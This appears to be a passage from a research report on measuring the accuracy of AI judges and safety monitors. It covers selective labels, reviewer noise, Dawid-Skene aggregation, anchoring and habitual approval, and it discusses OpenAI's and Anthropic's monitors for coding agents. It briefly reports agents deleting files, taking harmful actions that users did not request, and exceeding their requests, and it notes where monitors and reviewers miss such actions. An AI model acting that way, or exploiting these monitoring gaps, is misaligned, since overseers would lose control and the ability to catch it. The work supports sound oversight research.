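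Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how badly a model trained on selected cases can perform on the rest. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would need a blocked artery treated. The training labels came only from patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive test, partly because of symptoms that an ECG does not show. Among tested patients, the models ranked a patient who needed treatment above one who did not 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked a patient who had a serious heart problem within 30 days above one who did not only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing and means that higher scores went with lower risk. The size of the drop is inexact because the two groups were compared on different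 outcomes.

Schubert and colleagues then reproduced the reversal in a simulation and tried to correct it. Weights calculated only from the information the model had did not prevent the reversal, but weights based on the true selection probabilities, which also depended on information only the simulated doctors had, restored a useful ranking. In real data, nobody knows those probabilities unless a random-number generator picks the cases for an audit, because then the developer sets the probabilities and can store one with each case.

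### Queues, annoyed users and complaints

Even precision, which was correct when people reviewed every flag, depends on how cases are chosen for review. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the estimated share of positive results that are correct is unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination, but biased if doctors also use other information about the patient to decide.

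Review queues often use other information, such as the judge's confidence. Suppose 300 of the 875 flags are high-confidence and 240 of those are violations, while the other 575 include 160 violations. If reviewers have time for only 300 flags, precision appears to be 80% when they start with the most confident flags and about 28% when they start with the least confident, as a team might do to learn from hard cases. Reviewing all 300 high-confidence flags and a random fifth of the rest takes 415 reviews and gives the correct 46% on average, provided each flag in the random sample is counted five times.

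In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that if people audit the cases a judge is uncertain about and then average the results, the average can stay biased even after infinitely many audits. To correct for this, they weight each audit by the inverse of its probability of being selected and always keep some routine review. In their setting, a human review might cost $0.20 and a judge's score $0.01, so it makes sense to concentrate reviews where they are most informative, provided the weights correct the bias this introduces.

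Some teams pick cases to learn why a judge errs rather than how often. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source documents, sampled at most 12 cases from each group of similar outcomes, and its reviewers finished 88. The paper uses these reviews to explain apparent false alarms, and explicitly not to estimate how common they are. Because of the cap, a case from a small group is much more likely to be reviewed than one from a large group, so raw percentages from the 88 would overrepresent the rare groups.

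Bias from users' annoyance is harder to correct for. Suppose the judge's flags interrupt users, and 40% of users respond to a false alarm because it irritates them, but only 10% respond to a correct flag. The log then holds 190 rejects and 40 accepts, for an estimated precision of 17%. The chance of a response depends on whether the flag was correct, which is what the developer wants to learn, so the developer can't work out the right weights from the log alone. Reviewers also need to label a random sample of the flags that nobody answered. If they label a fifth of those 645 flags, they will find about 72 violations and 57 false alarms. Counting each of these five times and adding the users' responses brings the estimate back to 46%.

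Complaints and escalations can reveal violations that the judge missed, but they include only cases that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions.

OpenAI has used employee reports as evidence that the monitor for its internal coding agents works. According to IT Brief UK, the company said that over five months the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that this shows little if employees only catch obvious misbehaviour.

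The share of employee-reported violations that a judge flags equals its sensitivity only if employees are as likely to report a violation the judge misses as one it catches. That seems unlikely for coding agents, because a blatant act such as deleting the wrong files is easy for both a person and a model to detect. Suppose 150 of the 500 violations are obvious, and the invented judge catches all of them and 250 of the 350 subtle ones. If employees report 30 violations, all obvious, the judge will have flagged every reported violation, but its sensitivity is 80% overall and 71% on subtle violations.

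GovAI's objection is sound, but OpenAI's comparison is still worth making. If the monitor had missed some of the reported cases, that would have been a clear warning. A perfect result rules out poor detection of what people notice unaided, but it provides almost no evidence about other kinds of failure.

### Constructed positive cases

Random audits collect rare violations slowly and may never find any of the worst kinds. OpenAI reports that no real conversation reached the monitor's highest severity level in the same five months, out of tens of millions of coding sessions. Developers therefore also construct positive cases, either by writing them or by planting a fault in a harmless run. They know the label from the start and can make as many cases as they need. GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks.

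The main objection to constructed cases is that they may not resemble real ones. Medicine has the same problem with studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such studies often select people whose condition is more clear-cut than doctors see in practice, which it calls spectrum bias. It adds that separate sampling cannot show how common the disease is or how likely a person with a positive result is to have it. For the same reason, constructed cases cannot give prevalence or a judge's precision.

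*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) offers a rare direct comparison of how well a judge detects planted faults and naturally occurring ones. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk, planted single faults in correct runs, and had a small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, check every step. The judge caught 44 of the 50 runs in which the planted fault was that the agent stopped too early (88%, exact 95% interval 76% to 95%). The same model then worked as the support agent for 60 runs. A rule-based checker found that 13 of them had gone wrong, all by stopping too early, and the judge flagged only 6 of those (46%, exact 95% interval 19% to 75%). The two intervals just fail to overlap. In the seven runs the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the matter was settled, which none of the planted faults imitated. The study tested one small model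 judging its own work in one setting, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other judges.

Constructed positives can also make a judge look better than it is if it flags many correct runs too. Another version of Mohammadi's judge received only the customer's request and the final reply. For four of the six fault types, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so the judge could not detect the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, because it flagged the correct runs just as often. An 8-billion-parameter model caught 99% of all planted faults by flagging nearly everything. Mohammadi therefore recommends testing each faulty run together with the correct run it was made from, and reporting how much more often the judge flags the faulty one.

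Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks, a filter kept 80% of those and reviewers escalated 90% of what reached them, only about 65% of attacks would lead to a response. GovAI recommends sending the attacks through the whole pipeline and reporting the share that passes each stage.

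Constructed cases are useful for checking whether a judge can recognise a particular kind of violation, and a poor result on them is a strong reason to improve it. They do not fit into a weighted estimate, because a constructed case does not represent a known number of real ones. If 500 constructed cases were added to the invented example and the judge caught 475 of them, its measured sensitivity would rise from 80% to 87.5% without any change in how it handles real traffic. It is better to report the two results separately, and to base new constructed cases on the misses that random audits find.

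## Random reviewer error

Even when people review every case, they get some wrong. Suppose reviewers label all 10,000 actions in the invented example and work blind, meaning they never see the judge's verdict. Their mistakes usually lower the judge's score instead of canceling out over so many cases, and can cut measured sensitivity by more than half when violations are rare.

### One error rate, two, or one for each case

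In the simplest model of random error, every case has the same chance η of getting the wrong label. Angluin and Laird proposed this model in 1988 (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*). The rate η has to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information about the correct ones.

A second model has two error rates, one for positives that reviewers label negative and one for negatives that they label positive. Either rate may exceed one half as long as the two sum to less than one. The testers in Anthropic's coding study allowed 86% of the dangerous commands. Their rulings would still carry some information about danger if they blocked fewer than 14% of harmless commands.

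The third model gives each case its own error rate, which is more realistic because some cases are harder than others. Almost anyone can see that an agent shouldn't delete a customer database, but it is less clear whether "tidy up the folder" permits it to delete old drafts. Diochnos describes a version called Massart noise, in which the rate for every case is below one half. If most reviewers get a case wrong, their error isn't random in the sense used here, because adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

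### Blind reviewers who are right 90% of the time

Take reviewers who are right on 90% of violations and 90% of harmless actions, with errors unrelated to the judge's. They label 450 of the 500 violations positive, but also 950 of the 9,500 harmless actions. That makes 1,400 positive labels, almost three times the true number. On average, their labels compare with the judge's verdicts like this:

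| | Reviewer says positive | Reviewer says negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 407.5 | 467.5 | 875 |
| Judge passes | 992.5 | 8,132.5 | 9,125 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The judge's sensitivity now appears to be 407.5/1,400, or 29%, when it is really 80%. Its specificity appears to be 8,132.5/8,600, or 94.6%, which is almost correct.

Sensitivity falls so far because about two thirds of the positive labels belong to harmless actions. The judge flags 360 of the 450 real violations with positive labels, but only 47.5 of the 950 harmless actions. It correctly passes the other 902.5, but each counts as a miss. Specificity barely changes because only 50 of the 8,600 negative labels belong to mislabeled violations.

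If w is the share of the reviewers' positive labels that are correct, then

apparent sensitivity = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × (1 − specificity)

In the example w is 450/1,400, or 32%. It depends heavily on prevalence, even though the reviewers are equally careful in every column below:

| True prevalence | 1% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive labels that are correct | 8% | 32% | 90% |
| Apparent sensitivity (truly 80%) | 11% | 29% | 72.5% |
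| Apparent specificity (truly 95%) | 95% | 95% | 87.5% |

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023) works through a similar case with 1,000 items, of which 10% are positive. The classifier is right on 80% of each class, and the reference labels are right on 90%. Measured against those labels, the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 50% instead of 80%.

Precision hardly changes in the invented example, rising from 45.7% to 46.6%, but only because it was already close to 50%. An error rate of 10% on both classes pulls measured precision towards 50%, so a judge with a true precision of 90% would appear to have 82%.

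When violations are rare, reviewers' accuracy on harmless actions matters most. If reviewers labeled 99% of harmless actions and still 90% of violations correctly, the judge's apparent sensitivity would be 67%. If they instead labeled 90% of harmless actions and 99% of violations correctly, it would be only 31%. Training reviewers only to spot violations may therefore help very little.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a developer who knows how often reviewers err can calculate the judge's true sensitivity, provided that the reviewers' errors are independent of the judge's.

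### When judge and reviewers find the same cases hard

Reviewers who never see the judge's verdict can still make the same mistakes as the judge, because the same cases are hard for both. Suppose the reviewers again mislabel 50 violations and 950 harmless actions, but their mistakes are concentrated where the judge also errs. They recognise 390 of the 400 violations the judge caught, but only 60 of the 100 it missed. They also label as violations 190 of the judge's 475 false alarms (40%) and 760 of the 9,025 harmless actions it passed (about 8%).

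The judge and reviewers now agree on 580 positives. Apparent sensitivity is 41%, still far below the true value, but apparent precision is 66% instead of 46%, and apparent specificity rises to 97%. So when the same items are hard for both the judge and the reviewers, the judge can look better on some measures and worse on others, with the same number of reviewer errors. In the 1,000-item example from 2023, apparent sensitivity rises from 50% to 94% if the reference errors fall on the same items as the classifier's. Reviewers who can see the judge's verdict and follow it add more shared errors.

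### Why good judges become hard to tell apart

With a single error rate η, noisy labels at least keep judges in the right order of overall accuracy, on average. If a judge is wrong on a share R of cases, Diochnos shows that it will disagree with the noisy labels on a share

η + R(1 − 2η)

The invented judge is wrong on 5.75% of cases, so it disagrees with reviewers who are 90% accurate on 14.6% of cases. A perfect judge would disagree with them on 10%. If reviewers err at random at a rate of η, the measured gap between any two judges is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2η, which is 0.8 here. In Diochnos's bound, the number of cases needed to pick a good candidate grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with error-free reviewers, this requires about 1.6 times as many cases when η is 10% and more than six times as many when it is 30%.

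Sensitivity has no such guarantee. A perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 32%, only three points above the judge that catches 80% of violations. A judge that also catches 80% but wrongly flags 15% of harmless actions would score 36%, higher than the perfect judge, because it flags more of the harmless actions mislabelled as violations.

If reviewers have different error rates on positives and negatives, even the ranking of judges by overall accuracy can flip. The invented judge makes 575 errors (100 misses and 475 false alarms), while a more permissive judge makes 600 (300 of each). If reviewers overlook 40% of violations but mislabel only 1% of harmless actions, the first judge disagrees with them on about 781 actions on average and the second on 649, so the more permissive judge appears more accurate. Its 200 extra misses add few disagreements because the reviewers overlook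 many of the same violations.

### METR's test of four maintainers

A developer can estimate how noisy reviewers are by giving them cases whose correct label is already fairly certain. METR did this in a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents write patches (code changes) for 500 real software issues. The automated grader was a set of tests rather than a judge model, but METR still had to separate the grader's errors from the reviewers'.

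METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and said whether they would merge each one. For its main results, METR used their decisions on patches that passed the tests and counted every patch that failed as rejected. It partly checked this assumption on a small set of failed patches covering 27 issues, and found that a valid patch had failed the tests for only one issue.

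The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from people, and they accepted only 68% of these. Most of the rejected patches were probably close calls, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

On average, the tests passed 34.9 percentage points more of the AI patches than the maintainers accepted. METR then divided the maintainers' acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The tests' pass rate stayed the same because all the human patches pass the tests. The two gaps imply that about 58% of AI patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%, which becomes about 33% after the division. The adjustment therefore attributes roughly 11 of the 35 points to the maintainers' inconsistency.

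Some of the remaining gap surely comes from the tests. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), stronger tests for the same benchmark rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones.

Dividing by the baseline gives the right answer only if maintainers almost never accept a patch that they should reject. The figures above imply that they accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the division. If they wrongly accepted 10% of the patches they should have rejected, only about 51% would have deserved merging, and the gap would be 28 points instead of 24.

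The division also assumes that a good AI patch has the same 68% chance of acceptance as a human patch that was already merged, which is doubtful. A maintainer might recognise an old human patch and be more likely to accept it, and AI patches that deserve merging may be closer to the borderline. If maintainers accepted only half of the deserving AI patches, the gap would shrink to about 12 points. On the other hand, some projects may have raised their standards since merging the human patches, so part of the 32% rejection rate may reflect a change of policy rather than random error.

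The baseline is imprecise because it comes from so few patches. An acceptance rate of 68% is consistent with 32 of 47 patches being accepted, which has a 95% Wilson interval of about 54% to 80%. Using those endpoints in the division gives gaps of roughly 15 and 29 points. METR's published standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty.

The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so the study can't separate the effect of a strict reviewer from that of weak tests. The study is still good evidence that many patches by 2024 and 2025 agents passed the tests without being ready to merge. The exact size of the gap is much less certain, and METR would have overstated it without the 47 human patches.

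### Asking several reviewers

The usual remedy for random error is to have several people label each case and take the majority. If independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. In the invented example, this raises the judge's apparent sensitivity from 29% to 53% with three reviewers and to 69% with five. Using five reviewers requires 50,000 labels, and the result is still 11 points below the true sensitivity.

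Repeating only the labels that cause most of the error takes less reviewing. Two more reviewers could check each of the 1,400 actions that the first reviewer called positive, and the label could stay positive only if both agree. That takes 12,800 labels in total. On average, it leaves 364.5 real violations and 9.5 harmless actions with a positive label, and the judge's apparent sensitivity is 78%. Many real violations lose their positive label, so the rule gives a poor estimate of prevalence, but if errors are random, the violations that keep it are still representative of the rest. Actions are selected for rechecking based only on the first reviewer's label, never on whether the judge disagreed with it.

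Both methods rely on reviewers making independent errors. On a hard case where each reviewer has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three reviewers is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time.

### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote gives careless reviewers the same weight as careful ones. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the labels and each reviewer's error rates together, without needing to know any correct labels in advance. Suppose reviewers A, B and C each label the same 100 actions:

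| Who called the action a violation | Actions | Majority label | Final probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 | Positive | 99% |
| A and B | 8 | Positive | 96% |
| C and one of the others | 4 | Positive | 23% |
| A alone or B alone | 8 | Negative | 7% |
| C alone | 20 | Negative | Under 1% |
| Nobody | 48 | Negative | Under 1% |

(The third and fourth rows divide equally between A and B.) The method arrives at the last column as follows:

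1. **Guess the labels.** The majority vote gives 24 positives and 76 negatives.
2. **Estimate each reviewer's error rates from the guess.** A and B each flagged 22 of the 24 positives and 4 of the 76 negatives. C flagged 16 of the positives and 20 of the negatives, so C looks much less reliable.
3. **Recalculate the labels as probabilities.** Take an action that A and C flagged but B passed. Multiply the share of positives by the chance of each vote if the action is a violation: 0.24 × 22/24 × 2/24 × 16/24 = 0.0122. Then do the same for a harmless action: 0.76 × 4/76 × 72/76 × 20/76 = 0.0100. The probability of a violation is 0.0122/(0.0122 + 0.0100), or 55%.
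4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** with these probabilities in place of the yes-or-no labels until the numbers stop changing.

The method ends up giving that action only a 23% chance of being a violation, although two of the three reviewers flagged it. It estimates a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93% for A and B, but 61% and 71% for C, so C's vote does little to settle a disagreement between A and B.

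When reviewers are independent and each is equally accurate on both classes, the best weight for a reviewer who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), according to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026). One reviewer with 90% accuracy then outvotes two with 70%. A reviewer who is right only 30% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, because the formula reverses that reviewer's vote by giving it a negative weight.

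The Dawid-Skene method assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another once the true label is fixed. In the example, A and B look reliable mainly because they agree with each other. But perhaps A and B had the same training and share a misconception, while C understands the rule. The 100 votes could be exactly the same, and the method would still treat C as the weak reviewer. With three reviewers, the votes can't reveal this. The model has seven unknowns (prevalence and two error rates per reviewer) and the frequencies of the eight voting patterns supply only seven independent numbers, so the model fits perfectly whether or not the assumption holds.

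Case difficulty also breaks the assumption that reviewers err independently, because a hard case makes all of them more likely to err. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the method with GLAD, a model that assigns each item a difficulty. But GLAD assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to err in either direction, so it is a poor fit for reviewers who miss violations more often than they flag ones that aren't there.

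Panels of judge models show how serious shared errors can be. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points to shared prompts and failure modes as causes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that the majority of 17 judges was wrong on 23% of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. If 17 independent judges were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be wrong on only 4%.

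Small samples are a separate problem. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined the ratings of five judge models and compared the results with human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, the Dawid-Skene method had a rank correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. With samples of 50 summaries, the advantage almost disappeared (0.529 against 0.526), and with 50 translated segments the plain average was slightly better. Ahn's judges used rating scales, which require estimating many error rates per judge. Reviewers who make yes-or-no decisions have only two error rates each, but if 5% of actions are violations, a sample of 200 contains about ten, too few to estimate any reviewer's sensitivity well.

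A modest set of cases that experts have labelled carefully helps with both problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two raters, both language models, whose votes alone could not determine the error rates, so it used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

### Wrong labels in published benchmarks

Published benchmarks usually get more checking than a company's review log, but they still contain many wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found wrong labels in common test sets, and most of the errors were systematic, not random.

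Benchmarks for judges have the same problem. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, four of which test judges and reward models (models that score answers during training). They flagged an item if stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with its official label, which identified 874 of 19,164 items as suspect. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for this check, so it could have missed errors that strong models share.

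The rate of suspect labels varied widely with how the benchmark's builders had made the labels. Land and Bikel flagged under 1% of the items based on grade-school arithmetic, but 32% of the hard chat items in RM-Bench. In those chat items, the "correct" answer was often terse and the "wrong" answer was often detailed, with a planted mistake. The detailed answer could still be better overall. A judge that scores highly on such items may have learned the benchmark's labelling rule. One reward model agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, while its peers agreed with 38%.

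OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. Five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

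Label errors of a few percent matter most when the systems being compared have similar scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns that when leading systems are within a point of each other, wrong labels start to determine their ranking.

Software can help find wrong labels but does not replace human review. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven annotators spent about two years on a collection of document pages and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. An automated method estimated an error rate of 2% to 6% and found at most 23% of the wrong labels, because it relied on a model that had learned the same mistakes from the collection.

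Disagreement between models and a label is also weak evidence that the label is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. The official answer was wrong for 23.8% of these questions and correct for 65.4%.

Selecting cases because a model fails them makes label noise worse. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows that, in image benchmarks, cases selected this way include mislabeled ones. In the invented example, when reviewers are 90% accurate, the judge appears to miss 992.5 violations, but only 90 of them are real. A "hard" test set built from those apparent misses would have wrong labels on 91% of its cases.

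## Reviewers who approve by habit or follow the judge

Systematic reviewer bias means that reviewers tend to make mistakes in the same direction, for instance because they are all used to clicking "approve" or have already seen the judge's verdict. Adding reviewers helps when people make different mistakes, but it does not remove a bias they share. This bias is harder to notice than random error because reviewers who share it agree with one another, which makes their labels look reliable.

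### Why more votes do not remove a shared bias

Voting makes labels worse on cases that most reviewers get wrong, even if they err independently. It also adds little when the same influence affects all the reviewers, because five people who follow the same wrong verdict supply roughly one opinion.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed how students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When a quarter or half of the images showed cancerous cells, combining answers from more students reduced the share of cancerous cells missed. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes missed more as the number of voters rose from one to seven. The students knew the proportion in advance, which probably made most of them reluctant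 to call a cell cancerous.

### Approving by habit

Approving by habit can raise or lower a judge's score, depending on what reviewers are approving. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example make no mistakes on the cases they read, but approve half of all cases without reading them. If they review the judge's 875 flags, they accept about 638 of them, and the judge's precision appears to be 73% instead of 46%. If they review the actions themselves, they approve 250 of the 500 violations. Half of the judge's 400 correct flags then count as false alarms, and its precision appears to be 23%.

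A high approval rate may reflect habit, or it may mean that most requests deserve approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many of them click reflexively, but it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. In the invented example, a user who read every prompt would approve 95% of the actions. Research on older software makes habit plausible. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approvals for AI agents, cites findings that few people read or understand permission screens at installation, and that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs without really evaluating them. To measure habit, a developer needs cases with a known right answer.

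Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026, had one such case per person: the dangerous command planted in each session. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered, and approving the command did not run anything dangerous. The published counts give this table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
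| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a developer used the testers' decisions as labels, only the 143 commands they blocked would be positive cases. The classifier blocked 137 of these, so its sensitivity would appear to be about 96%, when it is really 89% (937/1,053). The same labels would also count its other 800 correct blocks as false alarms. Sensitivity comes out too high because the commands that testers noticed were also easier for the classifier, which blocked 88% of the dangerous commands that testers approved.

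More testers per command would make these labels worse. If every tester had an independent 13.6% chance of blocking a command, a majority vote of three testers would block 5% of commands, and a majority vote of five would block 2%.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in the session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length. This is consistent with approval by habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command appeared at a random point in the session. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

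The study also concerns Anthropic's own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People may read prompts more carefully when their own files are at risk, so ordinary users might block more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even at three times that rate, most dangerous commands would still get the wrong label.

Anthropic also has evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and people who choose manual approval may differ from those who don't. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe, but points out that the classifier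 would still have let 11% of the planted commands through.

People also approve dangerous actions because the prompt gives them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but would execute whatever code the script contains. Even a careful reviewer could give the wrong answer to that prompt, but showing them the script might fix the label.

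### Following the judge's verdict

Anchoring occurs when a verdict the reviewer has already seen pulls their own decision toward it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. A judge's verdict is much better evidence than a wheel of fortune, so it often makes sense for a reviewer to consider it. But this becomes a problem when a developer treats the reviewer's decision as an independent check on that verdict.

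In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much this matters for a model's score. They recruited 410 people to label themes in quotes from community conversations, 200 from New York and 200 from Boston. The New York quotes were about Covid and vaccines, and one theme was whether the speaker mentioned family or friends as a factor in a health decision. Five people labelled each quote. A control group worked without help, while other groups saw labels suggested by a language model. For the New York quotes, GPT-4's suggestions came in three forms: a plain list, a list that named AI as its source, and answers already highlighted on the screen.

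For each quote, Schroeder and colleagues treated the labels that at least three of the five people had chosen as correct. They then scored the model's own labels against these, using F1, which combines precision and recall (sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. The invented judge has a precision of 46% and a recall of 80%, so its F1 is 0.58.

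GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York themes was 0.47 when the labels came from the control group. It was 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. Llama 3.1 70B's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Both comparisons used majority-vote labels, so voting did not remove the effect.

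The share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five people chose also rose, from 8% without suggestions to 38% with the suggestions highlighted in advance. Majorities of three accepted 40% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and 81% to 87% in the three groups with suggestions, so telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

The usual quality checks did not reveal this. People failed 11.6% of the comprehension questions about the task, with no significant difference between groups, and those who saw suggestions felt more confident. A developer who looked only at agreement between reviewers would have concluded that the labels had improved. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. Of the 200 New York quotes, 4 received the label for basing a health decision on data in the control group, compared with 19 when people saw GPT-4's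 list.

The size of the effect may not carry over to judges that look for safety violations. The themes were subjective and the labellers were not experts, so they had good reason to rely on a suggestion. An expert deciding whether an agent deleted a database might ignore the suggestion. But many actions are less clear-cut, and reviewers are most likely to want help with those.

### Anchored reviewers in the invented example

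The 90% accurate reviewers in the invented example labelled all 10,000 actions without seeing the judge's verdict, and disagreed with it 1,460 times. Now suppose they see the verdict and give way in half of those disagreements, whichever side is right:

| | Compared with the truth | Blind reviewers | Reviewers who give way half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge | 94.25% | 85.4% | 92.7% |
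| Sensitivity | 80% | 29% | 56% |
| Precision | 46% | 47% | 73% |
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The judge's verdicts are the same in all three columns. Agreement and sensitivity are closer to their true values in the last column only because anchoring happens to offset part of the effect of random error. Precision in that column is already far too high. If reviewers deferred to the judge in 80% of disagreements, agreement would be 97.1%, which is higher than the judge's true accuracy.

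Labels from anchored reviewers also favour the judge whose verdicts the reviewers saw. A perfect new judge would agree with 92.1% of these labels and the old judge with 92.7%, so the perfect judge would appear slightly less accurate. On the blind reviewers' labels, the perfect judge would score 90% and the old judge 85.4%.

### Whether suggestions improve the labels

Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had no independent set of correct labels, so we cannot tell whether the reviewers were right to follow GPT-4's suggestions. They may have been, since someone who has to check a quote for 20 themes will overlook a few, and GPT-4's list could be a useful reminder. In that case, 0.47 was too low and 0.79 is closer to the truth.

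In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to sort tweets by whether they supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures, or were unrelated to them. Experts had already labeled some of the tweets. Students without suggestions matched the experts on 71% of these, and students with suggestions from a fixed model matched them on 91%.

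The model had learned from the same expert-labelled tweets, and its suggestions on them were right 97% of the time. A student who accepted every suggestion unread would have scored higher than the group did. On tweets outside its training set, the model was right only 68% of the time. The 91% therefore shows that good suggestions lead to good labels, but it is little evidence of what happens when a suggestion is wrong.

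Beck and colleagues also found evidence that most students kept thinking for themselves. Across both rounds, students with the fixed model accepted only 72% to 73% of its suggestions, with no increase over time. They often corrected the model when it mistook an unrelated tweet for a comment on government policy. One student in another group accepted almost everything and spent less than a second on each tweet, while everyone else took at least seven seconds. Beck and colleagues removed that student's labels, which they could do only because the software had recorded the time.

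The invented example shows why average label quality is the wrong measure for an evaluation set. When reviewers defer to the judge half the time, the share of correct labels rises from 90% to 92.1%, because the judge is right more often than they are. But on the 575 actions where the judge is wrong, the share falls from 90% to 45%. That could be a good trade for training a model, but it is a bad one for evaluation, which is meant to find those 575 errors.

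A better test assigns cases at random to reviewers who see the judge's verdict and reviewers who don't. Experts who have seen neither the verdict nor the reviewers' answers then label the same cases. The developer compares the two groups' accuracy separately on cases the judge got right and cases it got wrong. If the reviewers who saw the verdict are more accurate when the judge was right and no less accurate when it was wrong, showing the verdict improves their decisions.

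### Leniency and fatigue

A reviewer can read everything, form an independent view and still be too willing to approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence of such leniency, although it was not the paper's main subject. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions in a day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of those seven, so people who answer only a few prompts, written in plain language, can do far better than Anthropic's testers.

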